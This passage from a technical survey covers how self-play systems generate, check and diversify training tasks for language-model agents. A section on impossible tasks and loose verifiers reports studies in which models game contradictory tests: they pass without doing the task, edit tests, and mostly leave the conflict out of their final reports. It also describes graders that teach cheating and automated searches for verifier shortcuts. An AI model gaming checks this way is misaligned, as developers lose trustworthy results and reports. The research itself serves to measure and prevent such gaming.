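| Failure cases | Choose a plastic bottle; charge a gift card; do nothing. |

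The gate resets the database and runs all the code. It accepts the task only if the code runs without errors, the example solution passes the verification function, and every failure case fails it. Otherwise, the model gets the error message and can revise the task.

Requiring the example solution to pass removes tasks that nobody could complete, such as one that asked the agent to return an order that didn't exist. Used alone, however, this check favors lax verification functions. Suppose 5 of 100 verification functions accept anything, and the other 95 accept the example solution 15% of the time because the model often gets its own solution wrong. About 19 tasks would pass, and about a quarter of those would have lax functions. The failure cases are meant to catch these functions.

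Zhou and colleagues measured this effect on tasks written by a model with 8 billion parameters. For each version of the gate, one of the researchers read 50 attempts at tasks that had passed it.

| What the gate checks | Share of tasks that pass | Main fault in the tasks that pass |
|---|---|---|
| The verification function runs | 47.7% | no action could satisfy the function |
| It also accepts the example solution | 9.5% | the function accepts too much |
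| It also rejects the failure cases | 5.2% | the instruction leaves something out |

With the full gate, none of the 50 attempts passed when it should have failed, but a large share still failed through no fault of the agent. A typical instruction was "Help me return one of my latest orders", which didn't specify the order. The model that wrote the instruction had one order in mind, so its own solution passed. The agent had to guess among the recent orders, as with the doors in maze D.

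Training on these tasks raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average success rate in four tool-using environments from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the model wrote tasks without exploring and then judged its own attempts, reached 12.9%. The two methods differ in more than the gate, so the whole difference in results can't be attributed to it. The researchers also made a set of hand-checked tasks for one of the environments, and training on those worked even better there.

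People write lax verifiers too. Zhou and colleagues had to remove 40% of the tasks in the airline part of the benchmark they used for testing, because those tasks counted as solved if the agent did nothing.

A lighter version of this check can be run on large collections of tasks. Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) describes 4,504 tasks whose verification functions must return 0 on the untouched database and 1 after the reference solution. A smaller model then attempts each task 20 times to measure the task's difficulty. In one of the hardest, a pregnant customer asks a spa for a massage with soft pressure. The database lists the "Prenatal Massage" as medium pressure and the couples massage as light, so the correct booking is the couples massage. A stronger model, GLM-5.1, solved this task 22% of the time. Prime Intellect presents it as a test of whether the agent reads the data instead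 of trusting a name. But many human receptionists would probably book the prenatal massage too, so the task may be a gotcha, which replaying the reference solution can't rule out.

### Checks on injected bugs

An injected bug always has a working solution, the original code, so the gate in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* mainly checks that the bug is real and that the tests detect it. The generator submits the bug, a script that runs the tests, a program that reads the results, and a change that weakens the existing tests so they no longer reveal the bug. The agent that repairs the code sees the removed test code as its specification. The main checks are as follows.

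1. The test files exist in the original code, and they include every file that the weakening touches.
2. The script runs on the original code, its results are readable, and enough tests pass.
3. The bug changes at least a set number of files and makes at least a set number of passing tests fail.
4. Weakening the tests makes some of those failures disappear.
5. Every file that the bug changes contributes to it.

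The fifth check is called inverse mutation testing. The gate restores one changed file to its original state, leaves the rest of the bug in place and reruns the full tests. If none of the failing tests now passes, the gate rejects the whole bug. This stops a generator from making a bug look bigger by changing irrelevant files. The check will also reject some real bugs. If two files each break the only failing test, the test still fails when either one is restored, so the gate rejects the bug even though both files contribute to it.

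The generator loses 1 point for a bug that fails any check, slightly more than the 0.8 it loses for a valid bug that the policy always or never repairs. The researchers also tried a reward that ignored the solve rate and gave 1 for a valid bug and −1 for an invalid one. Agents trained this way did almost as well, so in this system, at least, rewarding difficulty added little once the bugs had to be valid. The researchers suspect that a single noisy number gives the generator too little information about what makes a bug hard.

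Valid bugs can still be trivial. When the generator was told only to introduce bugs, it tended to make one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Training on these bugs gave worse results than training on the bugs it made when told to remove large pieces of code or to undo past changes to the project.

### Agreement with the answer key

Many tasks have no earlier version to restore. In Skill Self-Play, Huang and colleagues had one copy of a model, the generator, write requests that another copy, the policy, must answer by choosing a software function and its inputs. The generator writes some tasks using "skills", which are reusable packages of rules, examples and checking code for one type of task. A task is valid if it has the right format, passes the skill's checking code, and has a reference answer that matches the policy's majority answer over ten attempts. Tasks written without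 a skill skip the second condition. Valid tasks earn the same difficulty reward as in Explorer-Zero, $1 - |2\hat{p} - 1|$, and invalid tasks earn nothing, whatever their difficulty.

The third condition catches many wrong keys without a stronger model, but it also rejects sound tasks. Suppose the key is right, and the policy gives the right answer three times in ten and the same wrong answer four times. The solve rate of 0.3 would have earned a reward of 0.6, but the gate rejects the task because the most common answer is wrong. The condition also lets some ambiguous tasks through. If a request has two equally plausible readings and the policy picks one at random each time, the reference answer wins the majority in about 38% of cases. The real figure could be higher, because the generator and the policy start as the same model and are probably biased toward the same readings.

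With this system, the average tool-use score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 60.2 to 66.7, compared with 64.1 for self-play that only filtered tasks after generation. The difference was much larger for Ministral-3-8B, whose score rose from 20.7 to 63.6 with skills but only to 20.8 without them. That model couldn't write valid tasks unaided, and filtering can't help if all the generated tasks are bad.

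### Training with the gate removed

The systems above combine a gate with other changes, so their results don't isolate the gate's effect. Pu and colleagues varied the gate separately in their program-prediction experiments, which used a 4-billion-parameter model. The gate ran each program twice and admitted it only if both runs finished with the same output. Without the gate, any response in the right format entered the pool.

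They also varied both rewards. The policy earned reward either for matching the program's true output or for agreement, in which case an answer shared by $k$ of 16 attempts earned $k/16$ whether or not it was right. The generator earned $1-p$, with $p$ measured against either the true output or the output the generator had claimed. The researchers ran seven of the eight combinations of rewards and gate, both in Python and in the small language with 15 operators. The model's initial accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language.

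| Gate | Policy rewarded for | Generator scored against | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | true output | true output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| on | agreement | true output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| on | agreement | claimed output | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| off | true output | true output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| off | true output | claimed output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| off | agreement | true output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
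| off | agreement | claimed output | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the gate mattered far more than either reward. Every policy trained with the gate improved greatly, even when the reward did not depend on the truth. Without it, every policy ended below 0.01.

The policies failed in two ways. A policy rewarded for agreement can score perfectly by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong. Without the gate, it did so within about 200 steps, reaching near-perfect agreement with almost no correct answers. A policy rewarded for true outputs can't score perfectly this way, but it failed because of the unpredictable programs in the pool, whose output depended on side effects or on details that change from run to run.

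To test how much leakage a gate can tolerate, the researchers let a fixed share of the failing programs through, using the agreement reward and claimed outputs. A 5% leak widened the gap between the policy's reward and its true accuracy during training from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test programs barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak but only 0.004 at 40%. Someone watching only a broader score that included other coding tests would have missed this collapse, because that score was 0.329 at a 40% leak, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and fell below its starting value only at 70%.

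These percentages are shares of the failing programs, so the share of bad tasks in the pool may be larger or smaller. For example, if only a tenth of the generator's programs were valid, admitting 5% of the invalid ones would make about 31% of the admitted programs bad.

In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that stayed strict. A constant 5% leak gave 0.668, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.481, though chance differences between runs may explain part of the gap.

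Pu and colleagues also report a "paradox" in which collapse came faster with a better-informed generator, one scored against true outputs. They observed this with the gate off and the policy rewarded for agreement. They suggest that such a generator writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for all the attempts to settle on one answer. The final accuracies in Python, 0.002 and 0.007, are too close to separate the two versions. In the small language, the policy with the better-informed generator ended well ahead, at 0.38 against 0.18, so the effect may be specific to Python or to the speed of the collapse.

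The researchers conclude that no reward they tested is enough without a gate, but their results support this only for environments that allow ambiguous tasks. The small language already excludes the ambiguous tasks a gate would remove, and policies rewarded for true outputs stayed close to their starting accuracy there without one. Accuracy was measured on 150 expressions, which gives a standard error of about 0.04. The experiments also don't show whether the generator would still have filled the pool with bad programs if it had earned nothing for unsolved tasks.

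### Impossible tasks and loose verifiers

An impossible task normally produces no reward and so no learning signal. That changes if the verifier accepts some incorrect attempts. If a fraction $p$ of attempts truly succeed and the verifier wrongly accepts a fraction $c$ of the rest, the measured solve rate is

$$\hat{p} = p + (1-p)\,c.$$

An impossible task with $c = 0.25$ has a pass rate of 0.25, which is close to the peak of several difficulty rewards, so the generator is rewarded for producing it. If two of eight attempts pass by cheating, the update reinforces them exactly as it would honest successes, and the policy learns to cheat.

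*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often language models cheat in this way. It takes existing programming tasks and changes the tests so that they contradict the instructions. One version changes a single expected value, and the other adds a second test that requires a different result for the same input. No honest solution can pass, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. For the tasks set in large codebases, the researchers checked that both the original solution and an empty answer failed the altered tests. They discarded 8.8% of the tasks with a changed value and 3.4% of those with an added test because one of the two passed.

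Under the strictest instructions, which told the model to stop and report any faulty test, GPT-5 passed 76% of the changed-value tasks in large codebases but only 2.9% of those based on short programming exercises. On the contradictory exercises, its cheating rate ranged from 1% to 92% depending on how strict the instructions were. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them without hurting performance on the solvable tasks, but they still cheated in other ways.

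Those models are now well out of date. In September and October 2026, Ozer and Nti ran newer models on 20 small tasks built on the same principle (*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, 2026).

| Model | Episodes with cheating | Cheating episodes in which it clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 240 | (none) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 19 |
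| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 | 0 |

The instructions told the models to follow the specification but also said that the task would be accepted once all the tests passed. This is ambiguous, so some of the cheating may just be a choice between conflicting instructions. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority and that reporting the conflict was acceptable, the models didn't cheat in any of the 280 new episodes. In 97% of the earlier cheating episodes, the model had recognized the conflict in its reasoning, yet most of the final reports didn't explain it clearly, which the ambiguity doesn't excuse. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten kinds of task, also found that current frontier models cheat often.

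Training a model with graders it can exploit can teach it to cheat. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, in coding environments with such graders. Its cheating rate on impossible programming exercises that it had not trained on rose from 3% to 38%. Other copies that had first learned written rules, including never to game an evaluation, also learned to cheat on these exercises.

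These results also weaken one of the four kinds of evidence, a pass by a strong model. A gate that accepted a pass by GPT-5.6 as proof of solvability would have admitted most of Ozer and Nti's impossible tasks.

### Strengthening verifiers

Loose verifiers, which can be passed without doing the task, are common. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had three language models look for such shortcuts in 1,860 command-line tasks. The models found at least one in 409 of them (22%).

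They then automated the repairs. Their system first moves grading into a separate workspace that the agent can't alter. One model then looks for ways to exploit the verifier and another fixes what it finds, for up to 15 rounds. Because a fix could also block honest solutions, each fix must pass three checks. A reviewer model confirms that the task still requires the same work, known honest solutions must still pass, and a fresh solver must complete the task without hints.

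The table shows results on 102 tasks for Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one that made the repairs.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Original | Separate grading | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Cheating, verifier's code hidden | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating, verifier's code visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Without the three checks, the repaired verifiers were somewhat harder to fool, with the last figure falling to 57.5%, but honest success dropped to 71.2%. Judged only on resistance to cheating, the damaged verifiers would have seemed better. One fix accepted all 11 stored solutions but would have rejected a new, equally valid one, and only the fresh solver exposed the problem.

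Even after the repairs, most cheating attempts succeed if the attacker can read the verifier's code. A policy in training usually can't, but over thousands of attempts it may learn how the verifier works by trial and error. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect on reinforcement learning to future work.

### Sound tasks that strict gates discard

Relying on a fresh solver also excludes tasks that are too hard for it. Zeng and colleagues used only tasks that a weaker model could already complete, so their results don't cover tasks too hard for that model. Any check that requires a solver to succeed has this limit, because it can't distinguish maze E from maze C.

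In Bailey and colleagues' theorem-proving experiments, a check that kept only target theorems proved by ordinary reinforcement learning would have discarded every theorem that only their own method proved.

A gate that relies on a supplied solution avoids this problem when the solution already exists, as it does when a generator breaks working code. If the generator has to work out the solution, its ability limits which tasks pass. Zhou and colleagues saw this effect when filtering made example solutions more uniform in length for tasks written by the 8-billion-parameter model, but not for those written by a 70-billion-parameter model. A check that runs each task twice discards a different group of sound tasks, those with real randomness, such as a card game in which good play improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it.

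Limits on difficulty, as well as the gate, can shrink the pool. Late in Pu and colleagues' strictest run, fewer than 1% of the generator's programs entered the pool, and learning stalled. Small leaks in the gate didn't increase that share, so the researchers attribute the shortage to the difficulty limits.

Checks should be stricter for flaws that do more harm in training. If the answer key is wrong or the verifier is loose, the policy learns the wrong thing. An impossible task with a reliable verifier mostly wastes attempts, so proof that a task can be solved is less important than proof that it is graded correctly. For example, some of the target theorems of Bailey and colleagues may be false, but Lean checks every proof.

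## Keeping tasks relevant and varied

A task can be solvable and correctly graded but still irrelevant because the situation would never occur in practice. For example, a generator rewarded when the policy fails could create a task in which a simulated car on a motorway meets a lorry reversing towards it at 90 kilometres an hour. The car can avoid a crash by moving into the free lane next to it, and the simulator correctly records whether it does, so the task would pass every check for solvability and grading.

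A generator can also find one good task and write thousands of near copies of it. Each copy may be sound, hard and even relevant, but after the first few hundred the policy has little left to learn from them. A generator needs some information about the target tasks to keep its tasks relevant, and about the other tasks in the pool to keep them varied, and it can't get either from a solve rate.

### Limits on improbable traffic

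One way to keep a generator close to the target tasks is to penalise it for improbable ones. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) did this for self-driving cars in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*. Their system, STRIVE, attacks a planner, the part of the car's software that decides where to drive next. It takes eight seconds of recorded city traffic, keeps the first two, and changes how the other vehicles move in the remaining six until the car crashes.

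STRIVE measures probability with a neural network trained on recorded traffic. The network describes each vehicle's next six seconds by a short list of numbers, $z$, and estimates how probable each $z$ is, given the road and the previous two seconds. STRIVE adjusts these numbers to bring some vehicle into contact with the planner's car, while keeping this penalty low:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma_i \log p(z_i).$$

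Here $N$ is the number of other vehicles, and the weight $\gamma_i$ falls towards zero for a vehicle that is about to hit the planner's car. The recordings contained no crashes, so a strict penalty would have made crashes very hard to produce. Only the attacking vehicle is therefore allowed to behave abnormally, and it still has to accelerate and steer like a car because the network's output passes through a simple model of how cars move.

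A second search then looks for a path that would have avoided the crash, and STRIVE discards the scene if there is none to be found. With a planner that followed hand-written rules, STRIVE caused crashes in 27.4% of scenes, compared with 1.2% of the unmodified versions, and it found an escape path for 86.8% of those crashes. However, the second search uses the future movements of every other vehicle, which the planner doesn't have. A scene in which a car swerves without warning could therefore pass this check even if the planner could avoid the crash only by luck, as in the maze with two identical doors.

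STRIVE's traffic model made the attacking cars drive more plausibly and made more of the crashes avoidable. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a simpler method that controlled one preselected car and used only physics and a few penalties to keep its driving plausible. For this comparison, the planner replayed recorded driving. The simpler method's attacking cars accelerated about twice as hard on average (2.00 against 0.98 metres per second squared) and ran off the drivable area more often (16.5% against 10.8%). Fewer of its crashes were avoidable (73.4% against 83.5%).

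Testing whether the scenes made the planner safer required training it on them. Its rules had adjustable settings, such as a maximum speed, so training meant trying many combinations and keeping the one with the fewest crashes.

| Scenes used to choose the settings | Crashes in new ordinary scenes | Crashes in new generated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 4.6% | 68.6% |
| Ordinary and generated | 6.0% | 51.4% |
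| Ordinary, with separate settings for danger chosen on generated scenes | 4.6% | 54.3% |

Adding the generated scenes cut crashes in similar scenes but increased them in ordinary driving. If a fraction $f$ of all driving resembles the generated scenes, the second row has a lower overall crash rate than the first only when

$$17.2f > 1.4(1-f),$$

which requires $f$ to be above about 7.5%. Situations this dangerous are presumably much rarer than that. The third row avoids most of the trade-off by adding a small learned component that watches the last two seconds of traffic and decides which settings to use.

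The scenes also exposed the planner's inability to change lanes. It failed most of the head-on and rear-end scenes with every combination of settings that the researchers tried. Those scenes were solvable and plausible enough, but more practice on them would be useless until someone added lane changes. Until then, they were useful for showing engineers what the planner lacked.

### Biased beliefs about hidden facts

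Practising on rare dangers can also make a policy act as if they were common. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of black ice, which a driver can't see in advance, so the right speed depends on how likely ice is. A policy that has practised mainly on icy roads may drive too slowly in fair weather, even if every one of those roads was realistic.

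This happens only with facts the policy can't find out in time. If the policy could see the ice, extra practice on icy roads would teach it to drive on them without affecting how it drives on clear roads.

A small game from the same paper shows how the bias changes a decision. The agent walks through up to eight rooms and then has to eat either an apple or a banana. Only one of them is correct, and nothing in the rooms indicates which. Eating the apple earns 3 when the apple is correct, eating the banana earns 10 when the banana is correct, and a wrong choice earns nothing. If the apple is correct 70% of the time, the two choices are worth

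$$0.7 \times 3 = 2.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3 \times 10 = 3.0,$$

so the agent should always eat the banana. Now suppose that a generator makes the apple correct in 80% of the training games. The apple appears to be worth 2.4 and the banana 2.0, so the policy learns to eat the apple. In real games, that earns 2.1 instead of 3.0.

Maximising regret can lead a generator to distort the odds in this way. While the policy always eats the banana, its regret is 3 in games where the apple is correct and 0 in the others, so the generator favours games with a correct apple. Once the policy switches to the apple, its regret is 10 in games where the banana is correct, so the generator favours those instead. In the experiment, the replay method, which trains on stored high-regret tasks, kept changing the odds and ended with the lowest scores, below random sampling.

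The simplest remedy is to let the generator choose the rooms but to draw the correct fruit at its true odds. Agents trained this way benefited from a gradual increase in the number of rooms and did best. For black ice, however, this remedy is too restrictive, because it prevents the generator from arranging extra practice on ice.

SAMPLR, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, keeps the extra practice and corrects what the policy learns from it. At each step:

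1. The policy sees the real training track, which may have a lot of ice, and chooses an action.
2. A second simulator copies the car's exact position and speed.
3. The second simulator redraws the ice according to how likely it really is, given everything the policy has observed so far.
4. The policy learns from what its action leads to in the second simulator.

The third step is an application of Bayes' rule. Suppose that 1% of roads are icy, and that frost appears on the verge of 80% of icy roads and 10% of clear ones. A driver who sees frost should put the chance of ice at

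$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 7\%.$$

If half the training roads were icy, the same frost would mean ice 89% of the time. By redrawing the ice at the 7% rate, SAMPLR lets the policy practise in the situations that icy roads lead to without learning to treat frost as a near-certain sign of ice.

The researchers tested this in a racing simulator, where training tracks had ice on one tile in 16 on average. They measured scores on copies of Formula 1 circuits, some with far more ice.

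| Ice on the test circuits | Random sampling | Replay | Replay with true ice rates | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in normal conditions | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR did best on the icy circuits without losing anything in normal conditions. Ordinary replay did worst throughout because it had trained the policy on too little ice, not because it had made the policy too cautious. Clear tracks allow higher scores and so leave room for more regret, which led the method to favour them. Even the direction of the bias is hard to predict from the generator's reward.

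SAMPLR requires the true frequency of each hidden fact and a simulator that can return to any exact state. The ice experiment supplied both perfectly. A developer whose policy reads email or repairs software would have to estimate the frequencies and might not have such a simulator.

### Questions written from documents

A developer can give the generator real material to work from instead of penalising improbable tasks. This matters for language models, which write a rather narrow range of tasks without source material. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had several models write 1,000 requests each and measured the spread with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct kinds of item in a set. The two most varied models, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, scored 12.0 and 11.1. With a collection of human-written instructions as source material,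 the best of four methods reached 29.1. The score does not measure the tasks' quality.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, used 20,000 web documents. One model plays both roles. As the "Challenger", it reads a passage and writes a question with an answer taken from the text, and as the "Reasoner", it has to answer without seeing the passage. The Challenger's reward for a valid question is

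$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(\operatorname{Var} - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right),$$

where Var is the variance of success over eight attempts, $p(1-p)$. The reward peaks at 1 when half the attempts succeed and falls to 0.04 when they all fail. A badly formatted question earns −0.1.

In one example, the passage gives the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon. Early in training, the model generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later, it used the same passage to generate a question about a fictional planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The question gives the sizes of the moon and star and the distance to the moon, and the solver must find the distance to the star. The story is contrived, but the question requires ordinary reasoning about proportions, and a reader can answer it without the passage.

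Some questions from a document won't have that property. Suppose the Challenger writes a multiple-choice question with four options about an obscure date. The Reasoner can only guess, so about two of its eight attempts will succeed, and the Challenger gets a reward of 0.82. This is the same problem as the maze with four identical doors. SPICE instructs the Challenger to write questions that a solver can answer without the document, but the reward doesn't enforce this.

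With the documents, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 43.9% on tests of mathematics and general reasoning, compared with 40.7% without them. The full system scored 44.9% in the paper's main comparison, so about one point of that gap may be noise. In the same comparison, R-Zero, in which the model writes mathematics questions without source material, scored 39.5%, and the program-writing system of Zhao and colleagues scored 40.7%.

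However, documents alone were not enough. When Liu and colleagues kept the documents but rewarded the Challenger with $1-p$, the average score fell from 44.9% to 40.7%, about the same as with no documents.

The choice of documents also decided what the model got better at, which is probably the clearest evidence that source material keeps tasks relevant.

| Documents | Mathematics tests | General reasoning tests |
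|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 53.4% | 29.8% |
| General reasoning only | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| Both | 50.6% | 35.0% |

### Tasks built from existing environments

For an agent that takes actions, a working environment takes the place of a document. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the environment's code unchanged and adds a layer that changes how the agent interacts with it. The layer has three kinds of component, which work as follows for the simulated household task "put a clean mug on the desk".

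| Component | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | the starting situation | hide the mug in a closed drawer |
| Contract | what the agent can do or see | cut the description of the room to two sentences |
| Chain | the length of the task | afterwards, heat a potato and put it on the countertop |

A language model chooses the components. It reads a batch of the policy's attempts, diagnoses what went wrong, adds components that target that weakness, and lets the policy try again. It rejects changes that make the task trivial or apparently impossible and revises those that get the difficulty wrong. In one case, the researchers specified the weakness themselves, which was that a software agent was submitting repairs without running the failing test. The system added a Contract that blocked any submission until the agent had run the tests.

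The environment's original verifier still checks whether the mug is on the desk, so the generator never has to write an answer key. This removes a common source of bad grading, but it does not keep the task relevant. In one of the paper's examples, the agent loses a command that takes it straight to any location and has to search step by step. If the command is available in the target tasks, the agent is practising a skill it won't need. A Contract that hides part of a description could also hide the only clue to solving the task.

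The largest reported gain came from giving written advice to a model whose weights stayed fixed, rather than from reinforcement learning. The researchers extracted this advice from attempts in the modified environments. On unfamiliar kinds of household task, the model succeeded 70.4% of the time with it, compared with 61.4% with advice from the original environments and 60.7% with no advice.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, once on the original environments and once on the modified ones. Training on the modified environments raised success on familiar kinds of household task from 81.4% to 87.9%, but lowered it on unfamiliar kinds from 89.6% to 88.8%. In a simulated web shop, success rose from 66.0% to 67.4%. The modified environments helped most on tasks like those in training, and there is little sign here of a benefit on other tasks.

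Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) derive tasks from an environment's rules. In an airline's booking system, for instance, whether a customer can cancel depends on the cabin class, the time since booking and the insurance. Their system, GRADUS, has a language model list each action along with the conditions that lead to each outcome. It then combines these into longer tasks, such as changing a booking in a way that affects whether the customer can cancel it. GRADUS also records which outcomes the tasks have covered and directs the model towards the ones it has neglected.

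GRADUS also repairs failed tasks instead of discarding them. If the reference solution and a solver's attempt lead to different results in the environment, a model identifies which is at fault and sends it back for revision. Discarding failures removes the most complicated tasks first, since they are the easiest to get wrong.

In the main comparison, all systems used the same strong model to write tasks, the same 8-billion-parameter model to train on them, and the same amount of data. The trained model's average success over six sets of customer-service and in-car assistant tasks was 45% when the task writer had only the environment's rules and tools, 59% with the best alternative method, and 76% with GRADUS. The record of outcomes and the repairs both differed between these systems, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. GRADUS also doesn't use information about where the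 model being trained fails. It relies on covering the rules thoroughly, which is possible for an airline's refund policy but not for the open web.

### Rewarding resemblance to the target tasks

A developer who has some target tasks can reward the generator for producing tasks that resemble them. In *Adaptive Procedural Task Generation for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Fang, Savarese and colleagues (2020) trained a third network, a discriminator, to classify records of the policy's behaviour as coming from a generated task or the target task. The generator earned reward when the discriminator misclassified its tasks as the target, as long as the policy's average return on them stayed above a set minimum.

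In this method, the generator has to keep the policy succeeding, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. Training starts with tasks that the policy can learn easily and moves towards a target task that is too hard to learn directly. The discriminator compares experiences, not settings, so the method can work even if the developer doesn't know which settings would reproduce the target. But the policy must be able to attempt the target task throughout training.

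Developers want the policy to improve at the target tasks, and a generated task's resemblance to them is only a proxy for that. A more direct method is to train on the generated tasks and measure whether the policy gets better at the target ones. SOAR, a system that *CompassPlay* describes and re-implements, does this by training a copy of the policy on a group of generated tasks, testing the copy on reference problems, and giving every task in the group the gain in accuracy as its reward.

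The cost is high. In the re-implementation, each round needed 16 separate training runs to score 256 tasks, and these tasks shared only two to four different rewards between them. *CompassPlay* replaces the trial training with a calculation. The generator's reward is the cosine of the angle between the task's gradient and the reference gradient:

$$r_{\cos} = \frac{\langle g,\, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}.$$

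The numerator is the inner product of two gradients, both taken from correct solutions. It estimates how much a small update on the task helps with the reference problems. Dividing by the gradients' lengths stops the generator from earning more reward just by writing tasks with large gradients. Only tasks that the policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails can earn this reward.

In the programming experiment, the reference was 32 mathematics problems that the generator never saw. Each figure below is the mean of three runs, followed by the standard deviation.

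| Generator's reward | Programming tests | Mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, $1-p$ | 56.9% ± 0.7 | 47.7% ± 1.1 |
| Gradient direction | 58.4% ± 0.2 | 50.4% ± 2.9 |

The gains are 1.5 points in programming and 2.7 in mathematics. The evidence is stronger in programming, even though the reference problems were mathematical. The programming gain is about three and a half times its standard error, while the mathematics gain is only about one and a half times its standard error because the runs varied so much. Gradient direction also takes longer per step, and when both methods had used 69 hours of GPU time, it led by 1.0 point in programming and 0.7 in mathematics.

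In the same tests, SOAR used more computing time than either of the other methods and left the model less accurate than when it started. This is weak evidence against the idea because it comes from one short run of a re-implementation that differed from the original method in five ways.

The theorem-proving experiment had a different problem. Its reference gradient came from the proof of the theorem the generator had just read, and the easiest way to match that gradient is to write the same theorem again. By round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near copies of their source, and at a later check most were the original with the names changed. With a difficulty reward, the copying rate was below 1% by round 40.

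The researchers' remedy was to multiply the reward by a measure of novelty,

$$r = r_{\cos}\,(1 - J),$$

where $J$ is the share of words and symbols that the two statements have in common, out of all those in either. A copy with a cosine of 0.98 and an overlap of 0.95 now earns 0.05, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.2 earns 0.4. The copying rate stayed below 0.5% from round 60 onwards. Novelty alone was no substitute for relevance. Averaged over rounds 15 to 115, the policy was ahead of the difficulty-only version by 14 proved theorems with the combined reward and by 3 with the cosine alone. With novelty alone, it was 8 behind.

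The programming experiment avoided copying because the generator had no access to the reference problems. Hiding them is probably safer when possible, since a word count can't detect a theorem restated in different terms.

### One failure, repeated

Most of these rewards score each task separately, so they place no value on variety. If the generator produces task $\theta$ with probability $G(\theta)$ and the task earns $r(\theta)$, its average reward is

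$$\sum_{\theta} G(\theta)\,r(\theta).$$

The expected reward is largest when $G$ puts all its weight on the task with the highest reward. If one kind of question earns 0.90 and fifty others earn 0.89, the best strategy is to write only the first kind. The policy will eventually learn to solve it, but in many systems the policy stays fixed while the generator trains, so nothing discourages repetition in that period. Once the policy learns to solve that kind, the generator can move to another narrow kind of task and later return to the first, as in the rock-paper-scissors cycle. PROPEL drifted towards sorting problems for a related reason, since its policy stayed fixed throughout.

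R-Zero tries to prevent this by penalizing questions whose wording resembles that of others in the same batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that this penalty fell during training while actual repetition rose. Questions with different wording can have the same solution, as when a problem about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits becomes one about the number of cars and motorcycles and their wheels. The penalty also did not cover similarity to earlier batches, so the generator could reuse old questions without losing reward. A language model judged 71% of R-Zero's new questions to be duplicates of earlier ones, and this share later rose to 84%.

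Their own system, R-Diverse, has a second model translate each question into a short program that solves it, with the story and the names removed. It then compares the programs. It also remembers every usable question from earlier rounds and subtracts

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\; s_{\max} - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\; s_{\text{mean}} - 0.25),$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the question's similarity to the closest old one and $s_{\text{mean}}$ is its average similarity to all of them. A question that scores 0.9 and 0.35 loses 0.25, which is half of the highest difficulty reward available.

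The share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53% over training, so more than half the questions were still repeats. Even so, R-Diverse kept improving for longer than R-Zero. With a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's mathematics average peaked at 49.1% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6%. R-Diverse was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 52.6%. Removing both the penalty for resembling old questions and the replay of some of those questions to the policy lowered its score to 49.6%, and comparing wording instead of programs lowered it to 50.5%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that translation into programs may not work for tasks that are hard to formalise.

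Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, used a much cruder method on the same R-Zero loop. For each batch, they blocked a new random 15% or 25% of the generator's words and word fragments, except those needed for formatting, so that it could not keep reusing one template. Without blocking, nearly all the loss of variety occurred between the first and second rounds, which suggests that a developer who waits for signs of trouble will act too late.

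| Average on mathematics tests | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.1% | 38.9% |
| No blocking | 38.3% | 39.4% |
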